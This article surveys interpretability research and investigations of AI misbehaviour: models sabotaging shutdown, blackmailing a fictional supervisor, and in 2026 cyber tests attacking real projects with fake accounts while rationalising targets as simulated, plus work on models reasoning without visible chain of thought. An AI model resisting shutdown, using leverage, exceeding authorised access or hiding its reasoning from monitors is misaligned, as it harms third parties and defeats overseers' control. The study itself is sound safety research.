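A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post accepted the data but disputed the conclusion. Theorists have long predicted that AI systems will avoid shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal (instrumental convergence). The commenter argued that a model resisting shutdown to finish some maths problems fits this prediction, and that an explicit instruction only outweighs that reasoning for now. One of the researchers replied that it matters where the goal comes from. A prompt can limit a goal that it supplies, but an instruction might not override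 a goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next.

The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because the goal always came from the prompt. Another commenter suggested a better test, in which the model acquires the conflicting goal in fine-tuning.

Ambiguity alone also fits some of Palisade's results poorly. OpenAI trains its models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, so moving the shutdown instruction into the developer's message should have made its priority clearer, but the models resisted more often. Setting o4-mini to reason for longer more than doubled its rate of sabotage. Palisade could not explain either result.

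Changing the prompt also does not show how a model represents the two instructions or selects between them. Activation patching between the ambiguous and clarified prompts might help locate where in the model that selection happens.

How the behaviour arose in training is also uncertain. Palisade suggests that models learn to get around obstacles as they are trained to achieve objectives. A commenter on Palisade's post proposed that reasoning models act as if an automatic grader were about to score them on the task. The commenter wrote a prompt that awarded points for shutting down after a warning. Adding that the model would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance. This result fits the commenter's proposal, but the experiment changed only the prompt. To show that training on graded tasks produced the behaviour, researchers would have to compare a model before and after that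 training.

### Blackmail in place of sabotage

Another well-known test gives a model access to a company's fictional emails. The model learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and many models respond with blackmail. According to Nanda, Rajamanoharan found that a model still resorted to blackmail when told in the prompt that it was human, and that a model advising another AI recommended that the other AI preserve itself. A model playing a part in a story might give that advice, but a model trying to save only itself would have no reason to.

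Removing the goal conflict ended shutdown resistance but not blackmail. In Anthropic's tests, quoted in a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most models still blackmailed when they had no explicit goal and the replacement system had the same priorities. Instructions that conflict with a task therefore can't fully explain blackmail.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, looked for the cause within the written reasoning. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. At each sentence, they had the model write the rest again 100 times. Because a model may repeat a deleted idea later, they kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and then compared the outcomes:

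importance = sum over outcomes *a* of *p′*(*a*) · log(*p′*(*a*)/*p*(*a*))

Here *p*(*a*) is how often outcome *a* follows when the sentence is present, and *p′*(*a*) is how often it follows when the idea is absent. The six outcomes range from accepting the situation to explicit blackmail. An importance of zero means that removing the idea did not change how often each outcome occurred.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as one declaring that the model's survival came first, scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes and blackmail normally followed 60% of the time, a score of 0.003 would mean a change of about four percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was more like a rationalisation than a cause.

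This conclusion is well supported for the sentences but less so for the motive. A plan to stop the shutdown by threatening the supervisor serves self-preservation even if the model never says so. Deleting the statement of that motive leaves the purpose in the plan, and the model's activations may still represent the threat that shutdown poses to it.

The same experiments show why researchers should be careful when editing a chain of thought by hand. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. When they instead selected sentences with those meanings from the model's own possible continuations, the rate changed much more, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text they would not have written themselves. Prompt edits avoid this problem, since a model does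 not normally write its own prompt.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

The DeepMind team found its hypothesis by reading Gemini's chain of thought, which may not have reflected the reasoning behind its behaviour. Nanda recommends treating written reasoning as a source of hypotheses. He trusts it more on hard tasks, where a model needs to write down intermediate steps, than on easy ones, where it can reach an answer first and write anything afterwards.

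Macar and colleagues found an example of reasoning that left out an important influence on the model's answer. They asked a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 replies in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They moved the opening sentences of each reply to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The hint had influenced many small decisions in the reasoning. For example, the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it was reconsidering, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

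Deciding whether to ignore a shutdown message is not hard, so Gemini's account of its reasons would have been weak evidence by itself. The prompt edits were stronger evidence because their effect did not depend on whether that account was true. They also worked on o3, whose reasoning OpenAI hides from users.

But the investigation still needed the chain of thought to suggest what to change, and newer models may reveal less in theirs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring written reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that it might not last. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) reported from tests at the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),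 a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

Better pretraining seems to be one reason. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better before fine-tuning also reason better without writing, and that some changes in architecture add to the effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, which reuses the same layers to allow more reasoning steps without adding layers. This would weaken one of Nanda's reasons for trusting written reasoning on hard tasks. He argued in 2025 that a model with about 100 layers could take at most that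 many steps before writing a word, and in practice perhaps five or ten.

A model might also leave its real reasons out of the text. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. OpenAI's later study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase this control. In the UK institute's tests, newer models were better at omitting specified content when told to, but still struggled to keep omitting it over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not measure how often models conceal their reasons unprompted.

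If researchers repeated the shutdown investigation on such a model, its chain of thought might discuss only the maths. They could still edit the prompt, but they would have to guess which changes to try or get ideas from another source, such as an activation verbaliser. If the model wrote down a false reason, removing that reason from the prompt might not change its behaviour. The researchers would then have evidence against the stated reason, but would still have to find the real one.

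## The 2026 cyber-testing incidents: finding causes after the fact

The shutdown scenarios were easy to rerun because researchers had built them as experiments. When a model does something harmful that nobody planned for, investigators have only the record of what happened and must build an experiment from it.

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The project did not accept the code. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the usual safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions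 that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. Across all models tested, AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. A harmful action alone is not enough to establish a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers had planted defamatory claims about Anthropic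 in the real ones. This looked deceptive, but the model had taken the claims for an attempt to manipulate it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts.

If Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character, better information should have stopped it.

### Replaying the attack

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a post from UK AISI, and a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describe how the institute tested this. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary, because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers generated a summary of the history up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, edited it, and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the responses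 to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

The researchers first removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some were about the maintainer, such as that the account was older than the exercise and that the task never mentioned it. Others were that the account was not an authorised target, that attacking it would affect real people, and that attacking it would not lead to the flag. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to all 16, and ran 25 replays for each.

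Adding clarifications did not lower the rate of attack. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays, which puts its true rate of continuing at roughly 89% or more. Continuing includes preparing another harmful action, so not every replay ended in a completed attack. Yet when the researchers stopped the model and asked, about four clarifications were enough for it to usually answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

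When the researchers changed only the information in the summary, the model's answers changed but its behaviour did not. This is strong causal evidence against the honest-mistake explanation, at least in its simple form.

When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", however, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues stress how worrying those three are, but the other 22 are just as important for explaining the behaviour, because they show that the model could act on what the summary contained. Good reasons to stop seem not to have been enough without an explicit instruction. The summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model was reading what looked like its own plan alongside facts that counted against it. Replays with the plan removed would show how much it contributed to the behaviour.

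Most of the other models in the comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the question. Six of the seven models often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

### The case for motivated reasoning

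Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusions that let it continue with its task. Their evidence comes mainly from Mythos 5's written reasoning and its answers to questions. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. A common one was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because no legitimate exercise would require an attack on a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

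Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 replays. It judged that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, and supported a link in only one.

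These results are good evidence of bias but weaker evidence that a drive to finish the task caused it. All the invalid arguments favoured continuing, but they also all favoured the false conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Because the maintainer was real, most arguments for the true conclusion would have been sound, and errors would tend to favour the false one whatever caused them. A better test would be a scenario in which the model could finish its task only if the target was real. If a drive to finish shapes the reasoning, the errors should then favour the conclusion that the target is real.

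According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement is about how the model treated other people, which the transcript shows directly, and not about whether its private reasoning was sincere.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during its cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July the company said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. It later concluded, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

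For the three incidents it studied in depth, Anthropic read the models' written reasoning, asked them follow-up questions and decoded their activations. It also resampled edited transcripts by changing the text before a chosen point and running the model again from there.

The most serious incident again involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public repository of Python software. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed each of its observations, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each observation was real and did not show them the earlier context. That context included a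 statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model some reason to doubt that the system was real.

Resampling provided better evidence. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. These raised the share of continuations acknowledging that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without them. When Anthropic instead inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model's beliefs therefore affected its actions, but a strong suspicion that the target was real was not enough to stop it.

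The position of a warning also mattered. When a reminder about the task's scope came last in the context, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time, and without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It could explain part of the AISI result, since those clarifications were spread through a long summary of an attack already under way. Putting the same 16 clarifications in the latest message would test this.

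The second incident shows how misleading a single transcript can be. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, then stopped after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic resampled from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Evidence of a real target therefore affected the model, but it stopped in the original run mostly by luck, so that transcript alone makes it look more restrained than it was.

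Anthropic also tried giving this model a way to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With this option, the model gave up within four turns every time it was resampled from the point where its original target went offline. This is strong evidence that having no way out contributed to the attack, and it suggests that providing one is an easy precaution.

In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model significantly less likely to proceed. A model attacked a real organisation during a test in all three incidents, but the same precaution would not have worked equally well in each. Evidence that the target was real would not have helped with Opus 4.7, because it already believed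 this.

### What decoded activations contributed

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. The model referred to its environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), a natural language autoencoder described something as real, although the surrounding text did not. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

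Anthropic considers these results only weak evidence of hidden doubt, and inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder's descriptions contained phrases like "a real Stripe Checkout page", but these might mean only that the page had the features of a payment page. Descriptions of activations from a simulated environment would show how often the autoencoder uses such phrases even when the page isn't real.

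The autoencoder's output also suggested that Mythos 5 was rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic points out that this could be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the phrase "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text.

Researchers could test whether any hidden doubt affected the model's behaviour by using steering to strengthen the doubt and checking whether the model stopped more often. For now, the transcript edits are much stronger evidence about causes than the decoded activations.

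### Training and the newer models

The two organisations' accounts of how training contributed are in some tension. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training favoured models whose conclusions depend partly on whether those conclusions help them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on. This is evidence against the training tasks having directly rewarded it, though an earlier stage of training could have produced it.

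Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Because this was a change to training itself, it is fairly good evidence about what reduces the problem, but it does not show what caused the problem.

The organisations also differ over why newer Claude models behave better, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes. AISI measured the behaviour more broadly in 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

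| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
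| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate can have different causes. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it ran into or expected obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack was easier. The newer Claude models cited scope or harm, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the improvement.

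Anthropic thinks that updated training caused the decline in biased reasoning, but it is cautious about the newer models. In its own replication of the Python incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These rates depend heavily on the scenario, since the rate in AISI's challenges was 1% or less. Steering the newer models against evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, could help show how much of the improvement depends on their recognising the test.

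### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators had less evidence after another incident that July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, of the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They worked mainly from transcripts and could not query the main model involved.

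Investigators can establish from transcripts alone what agents did, in what order, and what reasons the agents wrote down. They can also rule out some explanations, for instance if an agent acted before seeing the message that supposedly prompted it. But unless they can run the model, they cannot check whether different information would have changed its actions, or whether it would usually have done the same thing.

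Only resampling showed that the restraint of Anthropic's internal research model was unusual, which suggests how much this kind of test matters. The Hugging Face investigators might have reached the right explanation anyway, but they had no comparable way to test it.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR broader access for an independent review of Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

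### What investigators need

Finding the cause of an incident first requires an exact record of everything the model read and wrote. Summaries of its reasoning are a poor substitute. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran replays with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained refusals to continue. They think these refusals came from the model that wrote the summaries. Someone who saw only the summaries could easily have mistaken the refusals for the attacking model's reluctance.

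Investigators also need to run the same version of the model, with the same settings, many times. One replay with a changed fact reveals little if the model behaves differently from run to run. Replaying the unedited transcript repeatedly gives them a baseline for judging each change.

A replay is informative only if the simulated environment responds much as the real one did. Both AISI and Anthropic often resumed runs after the model had already made plans or taken harmful actions, so their results partly measure its tendency to continue. Starting some replays earlier would help explain why it chose that course. An incident with several cooperating agents would be harder to replay, because each agent's context depends on what the others do.

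Investigators with access to a model's activations can look for states that the model does not write about and then intervene on them. If they have the weights and the exact text, they do not strictly need saved activations, because they can recompute them, apart from small numerical differences. Saved activations become valuable when a company has retired the model, will not share its weights, or has kept only part of the text. Storing them is feasible for selected layers, since a million tokens with 4,000 two-byte numbers each take up 8 gigabytes per layer. Investigators can decode saved activations without the model, but they need the model itself for steering or patching.

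Finding the origin of a behaviour in training also requires the training data, earlier versions of the model and, ideally, the ability to retrain it with something changed. In practice only the developer has all of these, so outside investigators need its cooperation for this part of the explanation.

Replays may also become less informative as models improve. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it detected simulations too often. In the 100 hacking challenges, its output labelled the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs. If such a model attacks in a replay, it may do so because it has identified the target as simulated and the attack as harmless. Investigators would have to rely more on the record of the original incident, the only run in which the target was certainly real.

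## How research effort should be divided

Researchers explained shutdown resistance and the 2026 cyber incidents mostly by editing prompts and transcripts. This method may stop working as models get better at recognising replays and at reasoning without writing anything down. Some researchers want to prepare by building better tools for reading activations. Others would keep answering specific questions about current models and build new tools only where the old ones fail.

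The field is small, so a few dozen people changing direction would make a visible difference. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse-engineering networks. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability*, which covers "pragmatic" work among other approaches, estimates 30 to 60. The boundary between the two categories is not clear, and some researchers appear in both entries.

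The people who now disagree recently worked from a common list of problems. In January 2025 Lindsey of Anthropic, Nanda of Google DeepMind and Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). By the end of 2026 the Anthropic and Google DeepMind teams had both announced new priorities.

### Google DeepMind: start from a problem

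In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

Part of their reason was that models had become more interesting. Evaluation awareness, for instance, had been a theoretical worry for years, and researchers could now study it in a real model. The other part was disappointment that near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach, and that most existing methods struggled with long chains of thought and with models that act over many steps.

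The team's experience with SAEs shaped its advice. Its researchers had spent much of 2024 working on them, hoping to make any activation readable, and had measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. Nanda and colleagues now think they learned little about their real question in the first six months. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error meant. They learned far more from testing whether SAEs helped with tasks such as recognising harmful prompts, even though SAEs mostly didn't help.

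They therefore recommend working backwards from a goal to a proxy task. Their worked example has three steps:

1. **Purpose:** be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are.
2. **Stepping stone, or "North Star":** stop models from acting differently when someone is testing them.
3. **Proxy task:** take a current model whose behaviour depends on recognising tests, and try to suppress that dependence.

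A proxy task is useful only if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to the goal. Even a good proxy can fail if researchers optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that responds to phrases like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every model that lies without using such phrases. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to keep looking for such gaps in their proxies.

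The team allows research driven by curiosity, within limits. A researcher should start in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, explore for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then look for a task that confirms any insight gained. A researcher who finds no such task may extend the period once, but should otherwise move on.

One project they supervised began by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. The base model could also backtrack when given the "Wait", so the researchers guessed that it had the ability but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model, used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, and triggered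 the backtracking by steering. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers devised this test only after making their guess, which the team's rules allow.

Nanda and colleagues also advocate "method minimalism", which means spending a few days on prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought before trying anything elaborate, and developing new methods only for problems the simple ones can't solve. The shutdown investigation needed only prompting and reading the chain of thought. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, SAE features did no better than a direction made from one pair of prompts. Shone and Dunlap's finding that steering with a model's own neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods also fits this advice.

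The Sonnet example, which Nanda and colleagues use to introduce their approach, is less clear-cut than they suggest. Subtracting the direction increased misbehaviour, but it is unclear whether this happened because the model stopped believing it was being tested. The team says a side effect could explain the result, but doubts that it does. Finding out would take further experiments, and a team that had already suppressed the model's remarks about tests and seen its behaviour change might feel little pressure to run them.

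Nanda and colleagues want reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, but they think one more researcher would probably do more good on a safety-relevant task. A commenter on their post objected that important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. The team had already conceded that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much weight it deserves. They still expect the field to do too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy it most.

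### Anthropic: results within 6 to 18 months

Anthropic's team changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic science on how models think and generalise, including research that describes their cognition at other levels of abstraction.

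Lindsey's reasons mostly concern how models have changed and what they have done. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If outputs and written reasoning reveal less, the need for monitors that read activations becomes more urgent. Models have also attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, which has created demand for forensic work and for explanations the public can follow.

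Both priorities are risky. A monitor for unspoken misalignment is hard to validate because nobody has a list of the model's unspoken thoughts to check it against. When Anthropic looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, its verbaliser and its probe agreed only weakly. In Anthropic's incident investigations, edited transcripts provided better evidence about causes than decoded activations did. Those investigations show that root-cause analysis is useful, but not yet that it needs the tools interpretability teams specialise in.

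Lindsey and the DeepMind team have similar aims but work differently, according to a comparison that Nanda and colleagues wrote with Lindsey's help. Lindsey's team tends to pick an interesting question and try things until it finds out what is going on. He values objective tasks as a final check but is wary of letting them guide the research.

One project Lindsey supervised asked what "the Assistant" is, meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the main axis along which activations varied seemed to track this character. That gave them something to test, such as whether holding the model at the "assistant" end of the axis makes it harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. Nanda and colleagues reply that Lindsey's team can find something almost anywhere it looks because, unlike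 most researchers, it has very good research taste and is often among the first to examine a new frontier model.

### The case for understanding networks fully

Four days after the DeepMind announcement, Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field should keep trying to understand networks completely. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

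His first argument compares studying a model to debugging software. A programmer can insert commands that print one value at a time and piece together what went wrong. With a debugger, which shows the program's whole state as it runs, the programmer often discovers several false assumptions at once. On his view, editing a prompt and rerunning the model is like printing one value. Each experiment yields a few bits of information, and the conclusions drawn from them can be wrong, especially if the model is scheming.

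Gao's second argument is that what researchers learn from one model should still hold for later ones. If they don't know why an alignment method works, they won't know when it will stop working. He compares this to fixing a program by switching settings on and off until the bug disappears.

Gao disputes the common criticism that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can already test descriptions by simulating activations from them, and circuits by removing everything else. He admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but he takes this as a sign of how much room there is for progress. However, a test that every method fails cannot guide researchers' next steps, and it is unclear what a somewhat better score on the weaker measures is worth, a question that also troubled the DeepMind team about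 SAEs.

The evidence of progress is more persuasive. In 2022 researchers explained how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence, the task that Munigety later reused. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the MLPs. Gao's group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Its test is also slightly stricter, because the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with average values from the whole range of training text instead of from examples of the one task.

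Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his group trained new models to have few internal connections and did not explain existing ones. He guesses that "bridges" between a sparse model and an ordinary one could extend the method. He next aims to build a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, the first and smallest in OpenAI's series, and hopes researchers would learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

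DeepMind's advice is nearly the opposite. Nanda and colleagues leave toy models, GPT-2 small and artificial model organisms off their list of promising areas, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks of these models that will not generalise. They expect stronger justification for projects that use them.

Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. A commenter on his post thought it clearly was, because a model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. The commenter asked why Gao did not call the work pragmatic if he would settle for well-supported answers. The argument rules out certainty, but understanding can be useful without it, just as a debugger helps programmers without proving a program correct. The commenter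 also wanted ambitious work to continue, partly because it may carry over better to very different AI systems.

Another commenter's point about incentives seems stronger than the debugger analogy. Many practical methods find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which rewards models for hiding whatever sets it off. Someone who understood where the behaviour came from could correct it at the source. For example, "unlearning" is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but Shone and Dunlap report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead. A developer who looked only at test scores could easily have concluded that it was gone. But the researchers found this by examining neurons in existing models, without a complete account of any model.

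### Lists of features and automated researchers

Heimersheim suggests that listing the features active in a model may be easier than working out its circuits. If researchers had theoretical grounds for believing that the list was complete and used the model's own concepts, he thinks the list would be "close enough to mind-reading" to give them substantial confidence in the model's alignment.

To find these features, he suggests nudging an activation in various directions and measuring how strongly the model responds. A direction that the model uses should produce a larger response than an arbitrary one of the same length. This needs very little data and no labels. He and a researcher he mentored summarised the responses with a generalised measure of length:

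‖*x*‖ₚ = (|*x*₁|^*p* + |*x*₂|^*p* + …)^(1/*p*)

*x*₁ and *x*₂ are how far the nudge goes along each candidate direction. With *p* = 2 the formula gives ordinary length, and the model responds equally to all directions. For known steering directions and SAE directions they found *p* = 2.3. If responses follow the formula, a nudge split equally between two such directions has about 4% less effect than an equally long nudge along one of them (2^(1/2.3 − 1/2) ≈ 0.96), so the model does respond more strongly along these directions, but only slightly. Heimersheim suspects that a model's true features would have a higher *p*, and he warns that searching directly for a high *p* finds pathological directions.

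He expects such methods to last because they take no human concepts as input and depend only on mathematical regularities in the network. If a method has worked on several generations of models, he sees no reason for it to fail on the next merely because those models have concepts that people lack. A probe, by contrast, would fail when the model began to use concepts that nobody had labelled.

The reasoning is sound, but nobody has yet identified the true features of even one generation of models. New architectures, possibly including the looped design attributed to GPT-6 Astra, could also disturb the regularities. Even a complete list of features would only help decode a model's thoughts, without showing which ones affected its behaviour. That may be enough for Heimersheim's purpose, since someone checking whether a model is plotting anything may be satisfied to find no trace of a plot.

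Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, hopes the field will advance through scale. In the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho (2025) argues for general tools that would let engineers understand, debug and edit any model. Researchers can measure everything inside a network and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a cell. Methods like SAEs improve with more computing power, and AI agents can take over the tedious work of labelling and sorting components. Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, so he considers it far too early to give up. In *intentional design*, Goodfire has since added the aim of using interpretability to steer training.

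Automation doesn't necessarily favour building tools. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, wants agents to run large numbers of experiments directly on a network's neurons and circuits, and he criticises first training a second network to untangle the original. If he is right that neurons can be studied directly, much of the effort devoted to better dictionaries could go into questions about models. The AuditBench results suggest some caution about agents, which often had a useful white-box tool but failed to choose the right queries for it.

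*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a reply to both Nanda and Gao, proposes training an AI assistant solely to understand another model. Doing well at its training task, such as predicting what an intervention will do, should require learning something about the model's internal structure. The assistant also has to pass what it learns through a bottleneck that people can inspect. In Predictive Concept Decoders, one network compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions about the model using only that list.

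Predicting the effects of interventions would be a better training task than the one used for natural language autoencoders, because a wrong account of causes should lead to wrong predictions. But the assistant in the example learned to predict the model's behaviour from its activations, which it could do from correlations alone. In the toy model from the first section, such an assistant could list "the claim is true" and predict the reply correctly nine times out of ten.

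### Whether a metric can measure understanding

Yogesh's 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by practical results. It describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and another for whether a chosen metric improves. The post argues that teams working with activations take on extra difficulty, yet compete on the second scoreboard with teams that simply write better prompts. Projects then survive if they beat that baseline, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. Yogesh would rather researchers committed either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

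His main example is natural language autoencoders. He thinks they may fail on both counts, because nobody can trace a statement in a description back to a part of the activation, and because verbalisers confabulate. Both complaints are fair, but neither addresses a third use, suggesting where to look. In the case of the model that answered in Russian, the descriptions did not have to be reliable, because the researchers could check the training data.

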